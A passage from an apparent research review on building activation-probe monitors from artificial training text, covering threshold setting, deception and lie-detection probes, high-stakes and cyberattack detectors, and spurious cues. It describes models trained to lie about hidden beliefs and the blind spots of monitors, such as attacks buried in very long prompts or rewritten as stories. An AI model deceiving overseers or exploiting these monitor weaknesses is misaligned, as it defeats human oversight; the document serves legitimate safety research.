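| Artificial text | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Real text, all scores 1 lower | −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Real text, all scores 1 higher | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

The developers can fix both failures without any harmful examples by resetting τ so that 1 percent of real harmless conversations score above it. But suppose real harmful conversations score on average only 1 point higher than harmless ones. AUROC then falls to 0.76, and the monitor catches 9 percent of harmful cases at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The developers couldn't detect this problem from harmless conversations alone.

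The way developers calculate the threshold can matter as much as the training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a 1 percent false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled over all the harmless answers, whereas the described method averages the scores within each answer first. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe, lowered detection on a set of role-play scenarios from 96 to 73.2 percent.

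### Why the training text is artificial

Sometimes the behaviour is too rare to supply enough examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied how well probes work when developers have only 1 to 10 positive examples but plenty of ordinary ones. They trained some probes to detect spam emails and others to detect answers in which a model under pressure contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally. For the best probes, using all the negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) raised AUROC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each class. This is encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a modern language model.

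In other cases, real examples exist but are private. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for names, addresses and other personal information in English and Japanese messages. The interpretability company Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' data, and tested it on real ones. Probes on dictionary features transferred better than probes on raw activations, the reverse of what Kantamneni and colleagues found on their altered test sets. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how strictly Goodfire scored matches.

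There may be no real examples yet of deception by a highly capable model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken or playing a part.

### Text the model did not write

Training text is off-policy if a person or another model wrote it, and on-policy if the monitored model generated it. Goldowsky-Dill's main probe used off-policy text. The researchers put the same factual statements in the model's turn after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained the probe to distinguish the two cases. Because the statements were already written, the model never had to produce a lie itself.

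Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that their study found the way the text was produced matters much more for some behaviours than others, and most for those that depend on the intent behind a response. This makes sense because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what its author believes, while a bulleted list can be identified without knowing who wrote it.

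Text that a model wrote itself can be artificial if a prompt told the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies learned in further training. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is female and denying it when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the belief they denied.

A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design had a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies that models were prompted to tell and 0.75 on lies they were trained to tell. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. If the scores for lies and for honest answers each followed a bell curve with the same spread, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. So the probe was worse at ranking lies above honest answers, and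 its threshold was also poorly set for the trained models.

Cooney and colleagues also trained a "Did-You-Lie" probe on prompted lies that the model had written itself. They ask the model whether it has just lied, and the probe reads the activations at the yes or no answer. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on lies the model had been trained to tell. When the researchers used a prompt to produce the hidden belief about the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, while the Goldowsky-Dill design was already near chance. This suggests that the Goldowsky-Dill probe failed because of the kind of lie, and that the additional training weakened the Did-You-Lie probe. The follow-up question also differs between the probes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the training text.

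### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, got better transfer with a property visible in the conversation. Their probe on Llama 3.3 70B detects when a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as in medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training text. Its early examples relied on obvious words to signal the stakes, so the researchers had it invent situations and then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label easily.

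The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical records, doctor-patient dialogues and conversations about mental health. However, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model monitor. The paper recommends using the probe as a first filter, because it needs about a millionth of the computation of a language model with similar accuracy.

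GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, which may explain some of the agreement, although people who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels. In handwritten tests, some words still misled the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but not when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding 32 labelled conversations from the test domains to the training data noticeably improved how well the probe ranked conversations from those domains.

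### Short prompts and very long ones

Real text can also differ from training text in length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors on validation data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Most of their probes saw only short prompts in training. The test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by placing a short request among code repositories:

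| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

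Averaging token scores fails because a 100-token attack is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms on long prompts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt then sets off an alarm 0.1 percent of the time if it has 1,000 tokens, and 59 percent of the time if it has 900,000.

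The 10-token window largely solved the length problem without the 22-fold increase in training cost that came from training on long prompts. But the same probe still missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns, and 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They could test for the change in length because they anticipated it, but real users may change their prompts in ways that no test set includes.

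### How much artificial text a probe needs

Varied data could mean more examples of each kind of conversation or more kinds of conversation. Checkervarty measured the difference for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The evaluation used 6,462 conversations from 14 datasets, four of which came from McKenzie's study.

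Four language models wrote the training conversations: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. They worked from two kinds of prompt. A general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation, and asked for one kind at a time. Checkervarty then trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with between 10 and 590 conversations from a single generator, drawing eight random samples at most sizes. The AUROCs, averaged over the four generators, were:

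| Concept and prompt | 10 conversations | 80 conversations | 590 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, general | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| High-stakes, detailed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply, general | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Harmful reply, detailed | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Follows instruction, general | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Follows instruction, detailed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the first two concepts, 80 conversations were nearly enough. Instruction probes kept improving well beyond that, and they depended heavily on the detailed prompt. They also depended on the generator. With 590 conversations from the detailed prompt, the instruction probe scored 0.93 when trained on DeepSeek's text and 0.71 when trained on Nemotron's. With the general prompt, more text from Llama lowered the instruction probe's score, from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590. Probes trained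 on the evaluation datasets reached about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the model's activations contained the necessary information.

To compare speeds of learning, Checkervarty fitted each curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where n is the number of conversations, L the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches and k its steepness. When n equals m, the score is halfway between L and U, so m is the half-gain size. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instructions.

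Instruction-following might simply be harder to learn, or one kind of failure might teach the probe little about the others. The six kinds in the evaluation included refusing a harmless request, answering an earlier question again and contradicting a document the user had supplied. To find out which explanation was right, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind alone, on all kinds together and on all kinds except the one in the test:

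| Measurement on generated text | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size using only the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size using all kinds | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the improvement that remained without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Probes learned a single kind of example about equally easily for every concept. The concepts differed in coverage, meaning how well examples of some kinds prepare a probe for the rest. Doctor-patient dialogues helped with other high-stakes conversations, but examples of one kind of instruction failure helped much less with another. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounted for 79 percent of the gap in half-gain size between instructions and the other two concepts, and for 66 percent when real conversations replaced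 generated ones.

The title's claim that coverage sets the amount of data is somewhat too strong. Across four monitored models, the concept and the evaluation dataset explained 42 to 45 percent of the variation in half-gain size, and about half remained unexplained. Among the instruction datasets, the generator explained about as much as the dataset. Checkervarty also used some real conversations to decide when to stop training, so the target text slightly influenced even the general-prompt probes.

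Developers can estimate coverage before they have seen any real traffic, by training on each generated kind and testing on the others. If T is the resulting AUROC and K the number of kinds, Checkervarty suggests multiplying the data needed for one kind by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

With six kinds, this gives 3.0 for generated conversations, where the instruction probes' transfer score T was 0.80, and 5.1 for real ones, where T was 0.59. The measured medians were 5.3 and 4.7. Generated conversations therefore looked more interchangeable than real ones, and a developer with only generated text would have budgeted too little.

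Adding more artificial text also won't help enough if it imitates real conversations poorly. Probes trained on enough real conversations of the tested kind approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while the medians for probes trained on generated conversations were only 0.84 to 0.96 across the three concepts.

### The behaviour or the marks of contrived text

A probe can learn a side effect of how researchers produced its training examples. Suppose x1 is 1 when a model is lying and −1 when it is honest, and x2 is 2 for contrived wording and −2 for ordinary wording. If every lie in the training set has contrived wording and every honest answer has ordinary wording, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights learns a direction proportional to x1 + 2·x2. Lies score 5 and honest answers score −5, so a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly.

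A real lie in ordinary wording scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the monitor misses it. An honest answer in ordinary wording scores even lower, at −5, so AUROC on ordinary text would still be perfect. An honest answer in contrived wording, such as a line in a play, scores 3 and sets off a false alarm.

Deception probes make mistakes of this kind. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, reports that these probes often flagged honest sarcasm, recitals and translations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests learned mainly the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words. Tyagi and Heimersheim may have found a milder version in their spam experiment. They had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam, but no extra ordinary email. Doubling the number of spam examples helped, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.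 The researchers suspect that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite user messages in benchmark format, a probe trained this way classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format. Training on benchmark questions and user messages in both formats reduced the error to 7.2 percent.

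The new probe may have learned less than that improvement suggests. Devbunova tested it on held-out examples from the same four collections, and DeepSeek-V3 had written every prompt in one of them. The probe could have learned to recognize the collections, for example by DeepSeek's way of writing benchmark questions.

Some evidence also supports deception probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance. But performance would also depend heavily on that choice if the probes tracked the instruction itself, or whether the model was obeying it.

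von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated lying from obedience. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther, and defined a lie as an answer that contradicts what the assistant would say. In the initial test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt. A harder test placed both answers after the character's prompt.

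In another test, the correct answer disobeyed an instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranked the lie as more honest:

| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
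| Goldowsky-Dill: role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney: follow-up question about lying | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski: facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The older probes clearly relied on more than honesty. The new probe's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its result with the character prompts is better evidence, since those characters did not appear in training. The new probe learned entirely from statements the model did not write and still did best, so choosing contrasts carefully can apparently matter more than having the model write its own examples.

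### Checks before relying on a monitor

Testing a detector on randomly held-out examples from its training collections is a weak check, because those examples share the same accidental cues. A better test leaves a whole domain or kind of behaviour out of training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a probe on one type of lie and scores it on others, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has said they intend harm, or contradicting its established description of itself.

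Matched examples help remove a cue that the researcher has identified, but other cues may remain. In von Klinski's comparison, one probe was trained on true and false answers to the same prompt. It had by far the largest training set, with 129,776 responses. Its score hardly changed when both answers followed the character's prompt, because the prompt had never helped distinguish true answers from false ones in its training. But it did worse than any other probe when the correct answer violated an instruction.

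A detector can pass several targeted tests and still fail on other inputs. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski's tests for misleading cues, including the one about obedience, but it scored 0.171 on answers placed after the same character prompt. The researchers infer that there are other misleading cues they haven't identified.

Even a monitor that succeeds on all ten held-out domains could still fail on up to 26 percent of domains, at 95 percent confidence. As with a failed search for a trigger, the result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit assumes the ten are a random sample of the domains where the monitor will be used. In practice, researchers choose domains they can think of and label, so the limit doesn't cover an unknown shift.

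Labelling is hardest for concealed beliefs. To show that a model is lying, a researcher must first establish that it believes something else, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. Their test models had to reveal their beliefs somewhere, and did so in their written reasoning. A probe's score on these models therefore provides little evidence about a model that never reveals its beliefs.
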